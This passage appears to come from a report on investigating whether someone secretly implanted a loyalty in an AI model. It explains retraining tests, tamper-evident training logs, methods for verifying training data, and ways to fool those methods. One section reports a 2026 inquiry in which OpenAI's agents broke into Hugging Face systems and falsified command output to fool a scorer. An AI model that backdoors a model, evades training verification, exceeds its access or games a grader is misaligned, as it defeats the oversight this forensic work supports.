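| Change only the random seed | Returns at similar strength | Returns at similar strength | Returns if the data has a strong pattern, but may otherwise vanish or favor someone else |

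The random seed is the number that determines the order of the examples and other chance elements of training. Retraining with a different seed shows whether the preference comes from the data or from chance in one run.

Investigators should replace any disputes they remove with neutral ones, so that the amount of training stays the same. They should also test some changes together. If the suspect batch and the exercise records could each produce the preference alone, removing only one would have little effect, and investigators might wrongly rule out both.

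In the hypothetical result, five runs on the original data with different seeds give A an average of 158 wins. Balancing the exercise records lowers the average to 150, and relabelling only the disputes outside the suspect batch lowers it to 155. Removing the suspect batch lowers it to 99, about the same as before the contractor's training. The batch therefore accounts for nearly all of the preference.

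The five runs matter because training does not repeat exactly. Different seeds give different models, and even with the same seed, chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. If A's wins vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 14 wins, and the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 6. With five runs of each, the drop of 8 after balancing the exercise records could easily be chance, but the drop of 59 after removing the batch could not.

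Detecting the effect of a single example takes far more runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) removed individual examples from the data of a small network and could measure the effect only by averaging over a very large number of runs, because variation between seeds hid it. Paulo and colleagues used 12 runs for each set of examples they removed. To test attribution scores more generally, researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of its data and compare the results with what the scores predicted. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) used 100 random halves of the data.

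Testing the original data and the four altered versions with five seeds each would take 25 runs, and combined changes would add more. That may be feasible for 20,000 post-training examples, but hardly anyone could repeat the pretraining of a large model even once. Investigators can test the suspect batch by starting from checkpoint 21 and repeating only the last 11 of the 32 intervals, if the contractor also saved the internal state of the training software. They have to start from the beginning to test the vague rule, because it affected labels throughout the data.

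Smaller models are a cheaper but less reliable substitute. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from separate runs of the same model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and some were negative for advice about careers and education. Removing data according to another model's scores was generally less effective than using the model's own. A small model may also fail to show the behavior at all, as happened with most of the smaller models in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code. If a small copy of the hypothetical model learned to favor A from the batch, investigators would have a good reason to run the full experiment, but a negative result would not rule out the batch as the cause.

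### Why the data was there

Assuming the recorded files are the ones the run used, the hypothetical experiment shows that the 250 disputes caused the preference, but not why they favored A. The engineer who uploaded them may have written them to favor A. The contractor may have asked for realistic examples, and an officer on A's staff may have supplied cases that A had won. Or honest labellers may have applied the vague rule to exercises that always used A's name for the head of the task force. If the examples were identical in all three scenarios, neither retraining the model nor examining its weights could tell them apart.

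Training data that causes harmful behavior can be produced by accident, as it was with OLMo 2. AllenAI collected answers from 20 models, had GPT-4o grade them, and automatically marked the highest-scoring answer as preferred. Sometimes that answer complied with a harmful request. Xiao and Aranguri attribute OLMo 2's lapses to this automated process and report that nobody deliberately added harmful examples. The evidence that it was an accident comes from the description of how AllenAI made the data, not from the attribution scores or the retraining.

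Attribution also can't fully explain why some examples matter more than others. Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential bad advice tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but the influence scores predicted its effect better than either quality did. A high score therefore doesn't mean that someone chose the example for its effect.

Someone can also plant malicious data that doesn't cause the behavior. If removing the batch had left A with 158 wins, the engineer might still have planted it in a failed attempt to create the preference. Investigators would then have to determine separately what caused the preference and what the engineer had tried to do. To establish what the engineer had tried to do, they would need the request for the disputes, earlier drafts, and the messages of the people who wrote and approved them.

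## Training records and how far they can be trusted

Investigators traced the hypothetical model's preference to a batch of 250 disputes through retraining. To learn who wrote the disputes and why the contractor used them, they depend on records made at the time. The AI company, the contractor and the command have to keep these records for every model because they can't know in advance which models will need investigating.

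### What to keep

Aviation investigators trace a pilot's error back to the supervision and the organization behind it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies the same approach to AI. It looks for causes in how developers built and trained the system, in the circumstances of a particular use, and in visible errors such as overlooking an instruction. It also lists the records that would test each kind of cause.

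The table does the same for the three explanations of the hypothetical preference. A *hash* in the table is a checksum designed so that finding a second file with the same checksum would take impractically long.

| Record | What it could confirm or exclude |
|---|---|
| A hash of every batch of training data, in the order the run read them | Helps exclude implantation through undeclared data and identifies the files to search for a misleading pattern |
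| Checkpoints, each with a hash | Help exclude a swap of the weights and date the preference |
| Changes to training code and settings | Support implantation through altered code, or an accident such as losing the line that showed who ran each exercise |
| Every version of the grader, with its scores | Supports implantation if someone reworded the grader to favor A, or ambiguity if its wording was vague from the start |
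| Labellers' identities, posts and instructions | Support ambiguity if honest labellers came mostly from A's headquarters, and count against it if someone told them to choose A |
| Drafts of the specification, with reasons for each change | Help separate an oversight from deliberate vagueness |
| Standing instructions and rosters from deployment | Point to the deployment documents if the preference disappears with an earlier roster |
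| Access logs | Help exclude people who could not have made a change, without showing what the others intended |
| Transcripts complete enough to replay | Confirm that the preference is real and help exclude innocent differences between the two officers' orders |

Emergent generalization is the hardest of the three explanations to confirm from training records, because no entry documents it directly. Investigators can support it by finding a misleading pattern in the training data and ruling out tampering and ambiguous specification. Ruling those out requires records of everything else that shaped the model.

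Banerjee and Aarne also recommend recording which model wrote each piece of synthetic data. In the hypothetical case, this would identify the older model from A's headquarters as the source of the 275 flight schedules. They further recommend logging every filter and conversion applied to the data, which would show when the contractor's software dropped the name of the officer who ran each exercise, and who had changed the software.

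People tend to keep only the final version of a document, so drafts are easily lost. If an early draft of the hypothetical rule had a sentence naming the officer who controls the drones, investigators would want to know who deleted it and what reason they gave.

Good records don't always reveal the cause of a model's behavior. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had its own records, yet it could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause the problem.

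Records also have to be kept until someone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in August 2025, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. If the 200 hypothetical disputes had accumulated evenly over four months, a 30-day limit would leave about 50 to replay. With the same 86 percent for A, the 95 percent interval would widen from 80.5–90.1 percent to about 74–93 percent. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer wherever an incident would be severe, even before anyone reports one.

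### Making records hard to alter

Anyone who can tamper with a model may also be able to tamper with the log of how it was made. A *hash chain* makes this harder. Each log entry gets a code computed from its contents and the previous entry's code, so a change to one entry affects every code that follows.

Suppose the contractor logs the three files that the run read between checkpoints 21 and 22 and gives each entry a code. To keep the arithmetic simple, each code is 7 times the previous code plus the number of examples in the file, keeping only the last three digits. Later, someone changes one file's count from 250 to 200 to hide fifty examples of disputes.

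| Entry | Examples logged | Original code | Correct code after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise records | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled disputes | 250, changed to 200 | 950 | 900 |
| Flight schedules | 275 | 925 | 575 |

If the editor leaves the old codes in place, anyone who recomputes them will find that the second one is wrong. A careful editor would replace the codes too. The altered log would then be consistent throughout, and only someone who had kept a copy of the old final code, 925, could detect the change.

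This toy code is also easy to cheat, because 1,250 examples would give the same result as 250. Real systems apply functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, to the whole entry, including the file's own hash, the account that uploaded it and the time.

Even with a real chain, the number 925 doesn't show what the original entry contained or who changed it. Investigators need a copy of the log itself to recover the contents. The chain also can't reveal data that nobody logged or statements that were false when entered. If the engineer wrote all 250 answers personally but recorded that officers from both headquarters had labelled them, the chain would preserve the false entry, and investigators would have to ask the officers whether they had done the labelling.

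The copies outside the contractor's control matter as much as the chain. An outside holder who receives the latest code once a month can expose later changes to anything logged before the last code arrived, but someone could still rewrite the entries made since. In the hypothetical case, the holder should be an office that answers to neither A nor B, such as an inspector general. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend write-once storage, copies in several locations and regular hash checks.

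A digital signature links an entry in the training records to a secret key. The signer uses the key to produce a code that anyone can check with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone used an engineer's key, but that person could have been a thief trying to frame the engineer.

Requiring two people to approve each change makes it harder for one insider to act alone, if the two are independent. Two officers on A's staff would be a poor check on a change that favors A. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve dataset changes and new model releases, with a log of who approved each release, what tests they ran and how they expected the model to behave. They also suggest testing data filters by planting known malicious examples. If the filters caught such examples in the month when the engineer uploaded the 250 disputes, investigators would have some evidence that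 nobody had disabled the filters. But Banerjee and Aarne admit that many such security measures slow developers down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

### Checking that training matched the records

Even a perfect log of data files doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on them, because someone could log one dataset and use another. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) called the problem of ruling this out *proof-of-training-data* in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In their setting, a developer gives a verifier the data, the code and settings, and the series of checkpoints, and the verifier tests whether training on that data produced those checkpoints.

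Rerunning the whole training process would cost too much to do often, so their method builds on an earlier scheme called proof-of-learning. In that scheme, the verifier picks two neighboring checkpoints, retrains from the first on the declared data and compares the result with the second. If *W*₀ and *W*₁ are the two checkpoints and *Ŵ*₁ is the verifier's version of the second, the error is

‖*Ŵ*₁ − *W*₁‖ / [½(‖*Ŵ*₁ − *W*₀‖ + ‖*W*₁ − *W*₀‖)]

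The error is the distance between the two versions of the weights, divided by the average distance the weights moved during the interval. It is never zero, because training doesn't repeat exactly, so the verifier has to set a tolerance.

Other researchers soon found ways to fool proof-of-learning. A dishonest developer could:

- choose "random" starting weights that already lie close to the finished model;
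- invent or reorder training examples so that each step moves the weights in a chosen direction;
- join the beginning of one training run to the end of another, which hides the data used early in the second run;
- fill the gap between two unrelated checkpoints with weighted averages of them.

Choi and colleagues counter the first two attacks by making the data determine the starting weights and the order of training. The developer hashes every example, joins the hashes together with one random number *r*, and hashes the result to get the random seed:

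seed = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *H*(*dₙ*), *r*)

Changing a single character in one example gives a different seed and therefore a completely different order of examples. The developer can't design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction, because the weights when training reaches each example depend on the order, and the order isn't fixed until the data is final.

The other two attacks fail a test of memory. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the verifier calculates

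memorization = average penalty on unseen text − penalty on *d*

Memorization of *d* should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d* and then slowly fade. An averaged checkpoint doesn't show the jump, and a model from a different run shows no memorization of the earlier data it supposedly learned from. Checking 1 percent of the examples takes about 1.3 percent of the original computation, not counting any retraining.

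The memory test can't find data the developer never declared, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one of 18 training intervals for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using either 50 percent more text of the same kind or 5 percent computer code. Both additions made the weights move unusually far in that interval, and repeating the training for that interval exposed the mismatch.

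Suppose the hypothetical engineer had added the 250 disputes without declaring them. If they were all in one interval with 375 declared examples, they would increase that interval's data by two-thirds and would probably be noticeable. If they were spread evenly through the other 19,750 examples, they would add 1.3 percent, less than any addition Choi and colleagues tried. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't catch small additions and can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training examples during training, so no one can hash them in advance.

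In the hypothetical case, however, the engineer declared the batch, so an accurately logged training run would pass every test. The method would establish that the contractor trained the model on the files in its log, which would rule out a later swap or an undeclared dataset large enough to detect, but it wouldn't show that the declared files were harmless. The random data order the method requires would also make the search through the checkpoints much less precise.

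Verifying a training run was still an unsolved problem in 2026. Hashes can expose a swapped model, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that the weights change at every step of training, so there is no fixed hash to check them against during a run. They think it is promising to make training exactly repeatable by auditors, but that this needs more research. Auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out tampering.

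They would also like developers to store the weights and other details of every training step, but they expect storage to be a major obstacle. The contractor's run had 800 steps of 25 examples each. If the hypothetical model had 70 billion weights of two bytes each, one copy would take 140 gigabytes, the 33 checkpoints about 4.6 terabytes, and a copy after every step about 112 terabytes. Pretraining takes far more steps. SHA-256 hashes of all 800 batches would fit in 26 kilobytes, so storage is no reason for a developer not to keep them.

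### What xAI disclosed about changes to Grok

Standing instructions are easier to track than training data because they are short and take effect at once. Even so, xAI twice in 2025 blamed Grok's behavior on unauthorized changes to its instructions, and outsiders could verify little of either explanation.

In February, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found the instruction to do so by asking Grok what its instructions were. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, and that the company had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. He quickly attributed the change to one person, but the public saw only his description of what had happened.

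In May, Grok began to bring up alleged violence against white people in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. It was answering normally again after a few hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI issued a statement on 16 May, The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports. The statement put the prompt change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reproduces part of it.

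xAI didn't name anyone this time. A system that records the time of a change would normally record the account as well, so the company may have known more than it published. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that whoever made the edit had circumvented the existing review process. heise adds that xAI didn't explain how that person got access or why nobody noticed at first. xAI also left unclear whether the same change explained Grok's answers questioning the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

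Afterwards, xAI promised tighter review and a 24-hour monitoring team, and it began publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Outsiders can now read and comment on each published version, but they can't be sure Grok receives the same one. They can ask the model to repeat its instructions and compare its answer with the published text. The change history, access logs and evidence of who acted remained inside the company. If the hypothetical command announced that an unnamed clerk had altered the roster without permission, B would have no better way to check that claim than outsiders had to check xAI's.

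### An outside inquiry at OpenAI

A more open inquiry took place in summer 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation. OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, to examine how the agents had behaved and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the researchers received and what they could conclude from it.

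The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers and studied two collections of records. One contained more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The other held about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited chains of thought. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts that it had selected for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI added a much larger set chosen by a simple text search. Investigators in the hypothetical case should also avoid relying on a sample picked by the contractor.

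Wijk and colleagues tested whether the transcripts were complete by looking for the action that had sent each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90 percent of the activity because some had lost sections. The hypothetical investigators could do the same with 100 random flight decisions. If they found a transcript for every one, the Wilson interval for the share of all decisions with transcripts would be about 96 to 100 percent.

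In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents had falsified the output of a command to try to fool the program that scored them. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. By the time OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights that could have let them edit or delete entries. The investigators thought it unlikely that this had altered the messages significantly, but they could have checked if a copy had been sent outside the agents' reach at the time.

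Some agents had begun to sign their messages after one accidentally posted under another's name. The signatures could show that two messages were signed with the same key, but no independent evidence established which agent had first claimed that key. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The report concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. An AI analyzed 100 agents and found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in finding solutions or other agents' records in 89. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60 percent and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent. Wijk and colleagues thought the two motives were often hard to separate, and they didn't have time to check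 the classifications carefully.

Wijk and colleagues had less confidence in these findings than they would have had in a simpler case. There was far too much text for them to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for much of the analysis. It made mistakes and often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. About 5 percent of the agents under investigation also ran on that model, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. In a military case, investigators should check important findings with a model from another developer, and shouldn't rely on one trained on the same suspect data.

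The investigators couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had closed off access to it, even for its own researchers. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. OpenAI set the dates and agreed a list of seven questions, which didn't include how the behavior had arisen in training. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had been trained to cooperate in certain cases, which might explain some of what they did, but the investigators could not pursue this. The inquiry therefore produced a lot of evidence about what the agents were trying to do, but almost none about whether anyone had taught them to do it. An investigation of the hypothetical model on the same terms would not address the question that matters most for A.

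OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, and Wijk and colleagues paraphrased the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and say this affected some drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

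Some readers thought these terms too restrictive. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent while OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial freedom similar to that of the US agency that investigates air crashes. Another commenter was glad to have more than OpenAI's own account. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the company's main findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it was published and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

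Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that only OpenAI's report covers events before and after the days that outsiders studied. If the contractor in the hypothetical case could set similar limits, it might share its deployment logs but withhold the records from the weeks of training.

### What official rules require

In May 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published guidance on AI data security with the National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies. It is the official text closest to the table of records. It recommends tracking where data came from, checking it with hashes, signing revisions and keeping a signed ledger that people can add to but not delete from. This would cover much of what investigators need to know about the 250 disputes. But the guidance is voluntary, and because it is about data, it offers little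 help with grader versions, labellers' instructions or drafts of a specification.

The Pentagon's rules are more general. Its ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, sets similar expectations for autonomous weapons, but a model that only assigns flights might not count as part of a weapon. Neither text lists the records in the table. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a security policy for AI and a framework of requirements for its suppliers, with data poisoning and tampering among the risks to address. The contractor's duties would depend on that framework and on its own contract.

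The EU's AI Act goes further on reporting. According to Ezell and colleagues, it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document their training and report serious incidents. A draft code of practice under the Act also called for an analysis of the root cause, though the EU had not yet explained how to conduct one or what information to base it on. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not require a report on the hypothetical model's behavior in service.

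Banerjee and Aarne argue that both governments and companies have neglected the risk that someone secretly modifies a model. Developers can follow a detailed, voluntary framework from the research organization RAND to protect a model from theft, but no equivalent exists for secret modification. Banerjee and Aarne ask the US standards agency NIST to write one, which would also be voluntary.

Even with better rules, suppliers would hold much of the evidence. A contract should therefore require each supplier to preserve its records as soon as the command reports a problem, and to give investigators access to them. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers prepare secure ways to provide access in advance, including access to the model on the company's premises. The AI company may supply the contractor rather than the command, and if the contract doesn't cover it, investigators may have to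 rely on its goodwill.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Replaying a dispute requires both the model and the messages, but the contractor's engineers who know how the model was trained may lack clearance to read the 200 disputes, and officers with clearance may have no right to see the AI company's data. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer might at first disclose only hashes of the data and weights, then bring the full files to an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust. An outside office could hold the hashes without learning any secrets, and investigators who later received the files could use them to check that nobody had changed the files since.

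## Proving intent and weighing the evidence together

The training log shows which engineer's account uploaded the 250 disputes that trained the hypothetical model to favor A, but not whether the engineer meant to help A. An accusation of tampering combines four findings, and each needs its own evidence.

| Finding | Evidence in the hypothetical case | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model prefers A | A wins 160 of 200 disputes with the names exchanged | Very little |
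| Certain data caused the preference | Without the batch, A's average falls from 158 wins to 99 | The archived files may differ from those in the original run |
| A particular person put the data there | One engineer's account uploaded the batch | Someone else may have used the account or supplied the file |
| That person meant the model to favor A | None so far | The engineer may not have known what the examples would do |

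The evidence gets weaker towards the bottom of the table. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe the same pattern in investigations of computer break-ins. Investigators can often tell from traces on a machine how an intruder got in, but they learn much less about who it was and why, because the code rarely reveals a motive. The result can also differ from what the intruder wanted, since some attacks fail and others do unintended damage.

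Investigators therefore need other kinds of evidence to establish a motive. Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into US government networks, came to light in 1998. According to Rid and Buchanan, investigators combined the digital traces with intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which might show newly installed communications equipment. They attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. In the hypothetical case, the equivalent evidence would be the engineer's messages, the request for the batch, and any payment or promise from A's staff.

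Even proof that the engineer meant to favor A would not show that A knew. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who learn that Shia activists in Saudi Arabia attacked the country's oil company. The investigators assume that Iran directed the activists, although the evidence doesn't support that link. Similarly, an engineer who once served under A might have acted alone out of admiration.

A rival might also have implanted the preference so that A would get into trouble. A supporter would want the preference to remain hidden, while a rival would want someone to find it. The hypothetical preference shows up in 86 percent of ordinary disputes, which is consistent with either a rival or a careless supporter. Investigators should ask who first reported it and how that person knew where to look, though an honest officer on B's staff could have noticed that B kept losing.

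A rival could imitate A's supporters too. Rid and Buchanan note that investigators often rely on an attacker's language and working hours, although both are easy to fake. A batch written in the style of A's staff papers and uploaded during their office hours is therefore weak evidence against them.

Someone could even copy a skewed batch into the contractor's archive after training to make an unintended preference look deliberate. The memory test described earlier can help detect this. If the deployed model predicts the text of the 250 disputes no better than similar text it has never seen, it probably didn't train on them.

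### A disputed flaw in Juniper's firewalls

A 2015 case shows how difficult the last two findings can be to make. In December of that year, Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, announced it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the software that runs its NetScreen firewalls. The code could let an attacker decrypt customers' private connections. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* reconstructs what happened from dozens of versions of the software.

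The flaw involved Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Dual EC uses two public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step it multiplies both by a secret number *s*. It outputs most of one coordinate of *sQ* and uses *sP* to make its next secret number. Suppose somebody knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Then

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

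so that person can calculate the next secret number from the output and predict everything the generator produces afterwards. The output omits two bytes of the coordinate, which leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try. As far as is publicly known, nobody can work out *d* from *P* and *Q* alone. An inspector therefore can't tell a harmless *Q* from one whose creator kept *d*.

Juniper's 2008 release of ScreenOS made four changes that the attack required:

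- It added Dual EC, with a *Q* that Juniper said it had generated itself.
- It drew new starting values from Dual EC at every call, instead of using another source every 10,000 calls.
- It let two functions share a loop counter, so a second generator that should have disguised the output never ran.
- It lengthened a random value that the firewall sends openly at the start of a connection from 20 to 32 bytes, which exposed enough of the output.

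Each change could be ordinary engineering or an honest mistake. As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made all four. The researchers installed their own *Q* on a NetScreen device and decrypted its connections, which showed that the attack works, but they could not determine why the engineers had made the changes. They suggest that Juniper's version history, bug reports, emails and engineers' memories might answer that, but Juniper refused to provide further details.

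In 2012 someone replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different value and updated the expected result of a self-test to match. An engineer with permission to change *Q* would also have had to update the self-test, so the edits alone don't prove bad intent. The case for tampering depends on Juniper's statement that nobody had authorized the edits.

Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear* (2021) offers an explanation for both sets of changes, based largely on unnamed sources. A former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees said that the Pentagon had made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts. Juniper agreed, although its engineers knew that some experts suspected a backdoor. If this is true, Juniper knowingly accepted a risk to keep a customer, but that doesn't show that it wanted anyone to exploit the flaw. The sources also don't establish what the Pentagon wanted.

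According to two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, made the 2012 change. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) attributed the intrusions only to a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit". According to CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*, the company also insisted that Dual EC had neither caused nor aided the break-in. The cryptographer Matthew Green called this technically true but said it obscured the main point, that the intruders had used their access to alter Dual EC.

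Bloomberg dates a second backdoor, a hidden master password, to 2014, but *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* found it in a version from April 2013. Bloomberg also reports that Juniper noticed the intrusion in 2012 but mistakenly thought the hackers only wanted trade secrets. Investigators who find one plausible motive should keep looking for others.

### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

When several pieces of evidence point in different directions, Bayes' rule shows how to combine them. Investigators give each explanation a *prior*, its probability before they consider the evidence. They multiply the prior by the probability of each piece of evidence if that explanation were true. Dividing each product by the sum of the products gives the *posterior*, the probability after considering the evidence:

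posterior = (prior × *p*₁ × *p*₂) / (sum of the same products for all explanations)

The table applies this to two results from the hypothetical case. The preference partly persisted despite an explicit rule, and it applied to A but not to similar officers. All the inputs are illustrative.

| | Implantation | Ambiguous specification | Emergent generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
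| Probability that the preference survives the rule | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability that it attaches to one person | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.028 | 0.00275 | 0.040 |
| Posterior | 40% | 4% | 57% |

The two results almost rule out a vague rule as the cause, but they leave emergence more likely than tampering. Before these results, the odds of tampering versus emergence were 1 to 8. A *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. For tampering versus emergence, it is 1.6 for the first result (0.8/0.5) and 3.5 for the second (0.7/0.2). Multiplying the initial odds by both ratios raises them to 0.7 to 1.

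Suppose investigators then learn that the contractor's labelling log has no entry for the 250 disputes. The training log lists the file, but no record shows who wrote the answers. If the probability of finding an unlogged batch favoring A is 0.5 under implantation and 0.05 under each of the other explanations, the posterior probabilities become 87 percent for implantation, 1 percent for ambiguity and 12 percent for emergence.

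This conclusion depends heavily on the 0.05 probability of a missing entry under each innocent explanation. The true figure could be higher, because the contractor may keep poor records or a rival may have deleted the entry to make an honest batch look suspicious. If it is 0.3, the probability of implantation falls to 52 percent, with 3 percent for ambiguity and 45 percent for emergence. Investigators can check the contractor's record-keeping by looking up 100 other batches in the labelling log. If five have no entry, poor record-keeping is uncommon, but if 30 have none, a missing entry is only weak evidence of implantation.

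The result also depends on the prior. If the prior probability of tampering were 1 percent instead of 5, and the other explanations kept their proportions, the 87 percent would fall to 56 percent. With a prior of 20 percent, it would rise to 97 percent. A low prior seems sensible, but the cases in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an online post about investigating models, can't supply the rate of tampering. The post lists ten cases of alarming behavior that turned out to have benign explanations. In one, a model invented search results when researchers fed it defamatory stories about its developer, apparently because it took the stories for an attempt to hijack its instructions. The cases were collected to show that innocent explanations are common, and they concern what models were trying to do, not whether people had tampered with them.

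### How the calculation can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, which may be wrong here. If a model has accidentally learned to favor A's name so strongly that the name outweighs the post, the name may well outweigh an explicit rule too. If 90 percent of such accidental preferences would survive the rule, instead of the 50 percent in the table, the joint probability under emergence is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18, instead of 0.10. The probability of implantation then falls from 40 to 27 percent before investigators consider the batch, and from 87 to 79 percent afterwards.

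Counting the same evidence twice can cause a larger error. Suppose an auditing agent flags the batch because the labelling log has no entry for it. If investigators treat the missing entry and the flag as separate evidence, their estimated probability of implantation rises from 87 to 98 percent, even though the flag adds no new information.

The four Juniper changes may not have been independent either. If they were, and each had a one in ten chance of appearing in an innocent release, the chance of all four appearing would be one in 10,000. But Dual EC produced 32 bytes at a time, so a single redesign might have led engineers to lengthen the other random values to match.

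Rid and Buchanan doubt that anyone can reduce attribution to a calculation, and they warn that mathematical formality can hide a lack of insight behind false precision. The hypothetical calculation is open to that criticism, because nobody has measured how often implanted preferences survive a new rule. It is still useful for finding which assumptions matter. Two investigators who disagree about A might find that they differ only on how often honest batches go unlogged, and they can check that.

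Experiments could replace some of the guesses. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes making two models that take the same bad action, one deliberately and one by mistake, and testing whether investigators can incriminate only the first. Researchers could adapt this by implanting a preference in 20 models and letting one arise by accident in another 20. If 16 of the implanted preferences persisted despite an explicit rule against them, the estimated persistence rate would be 0.8, but the 95 percent Wilson interval would run from 0.58 to 0.92.

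Investigators also have to explain the result to people who won't see the arithmetic. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, defines "very likely" as a probability of 80 to 95 percent and "roughly even chance" as 45 to 55 percent. In these terms, tampering in the hypothetical case is "very likely" if honest batches rarely go unlogged, but has only a "roughly even chance" if they often do.

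The directive separates confidence from likelihood. Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgment is, including the quality of the sources and the logic, and analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In a report on the hypothetical model, analysts might write that someone very likely implanted the preference, then add in a separate sentence that their confidence is low because the estimate depends on an untested assumption about the contractor's records. The National Intelligence University found that agencies use the terms for confidence inconsistently because the directive never defined the levels.

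### Whether accidental loyalties provide cover

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that if models often become loyal to people by accident, deliberate loyalties will be harder to punish. According to the essay, a loyalty would be among the most incriminating tendencies a model could have, but perhaps not incriminating enough to justify serious penalties. This would weaken deterrence, which in the essay's view can work against a human attacker, who has a career and freedom to lose, but not against an accident of training.

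Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that somebody tampered with a model to make it favor an obscure major, and that such tampering always works. If only one untampered model in 1,000 would favor the major by accident, finding the preference raises the chance of tampering to 91 percent. If accidents are ten times as common, the chance rises to only 50 percent.

The same reasoning explains why a preference for a famous beneficiary is weaker evidence of tampering. If one in ten untampered models favors a celebrated general, finding that preference raises the probability of tampering from 1 percent to only 9 percent. But a celebrated general probably also has more supporters with the means to tamper. If that makes the prior probability 5 percent, the same finding raises it to 34 percent. Fame therefore weakens the evidence, but by less than the rate of accidental preferences alone would suggest.

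An obscure beneficiary can be weaker evidence of tampering if investigators had to search for one. Suppose they test an untampered model on 1,000 little-known officers, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of being an accidental favorite. They would find at least one favorite about 63 percent of the time. A name found this way should count for much less than a name that investigators already had a reason to test. This problem is small in the hypothetical case because only A and B were in the disputes.

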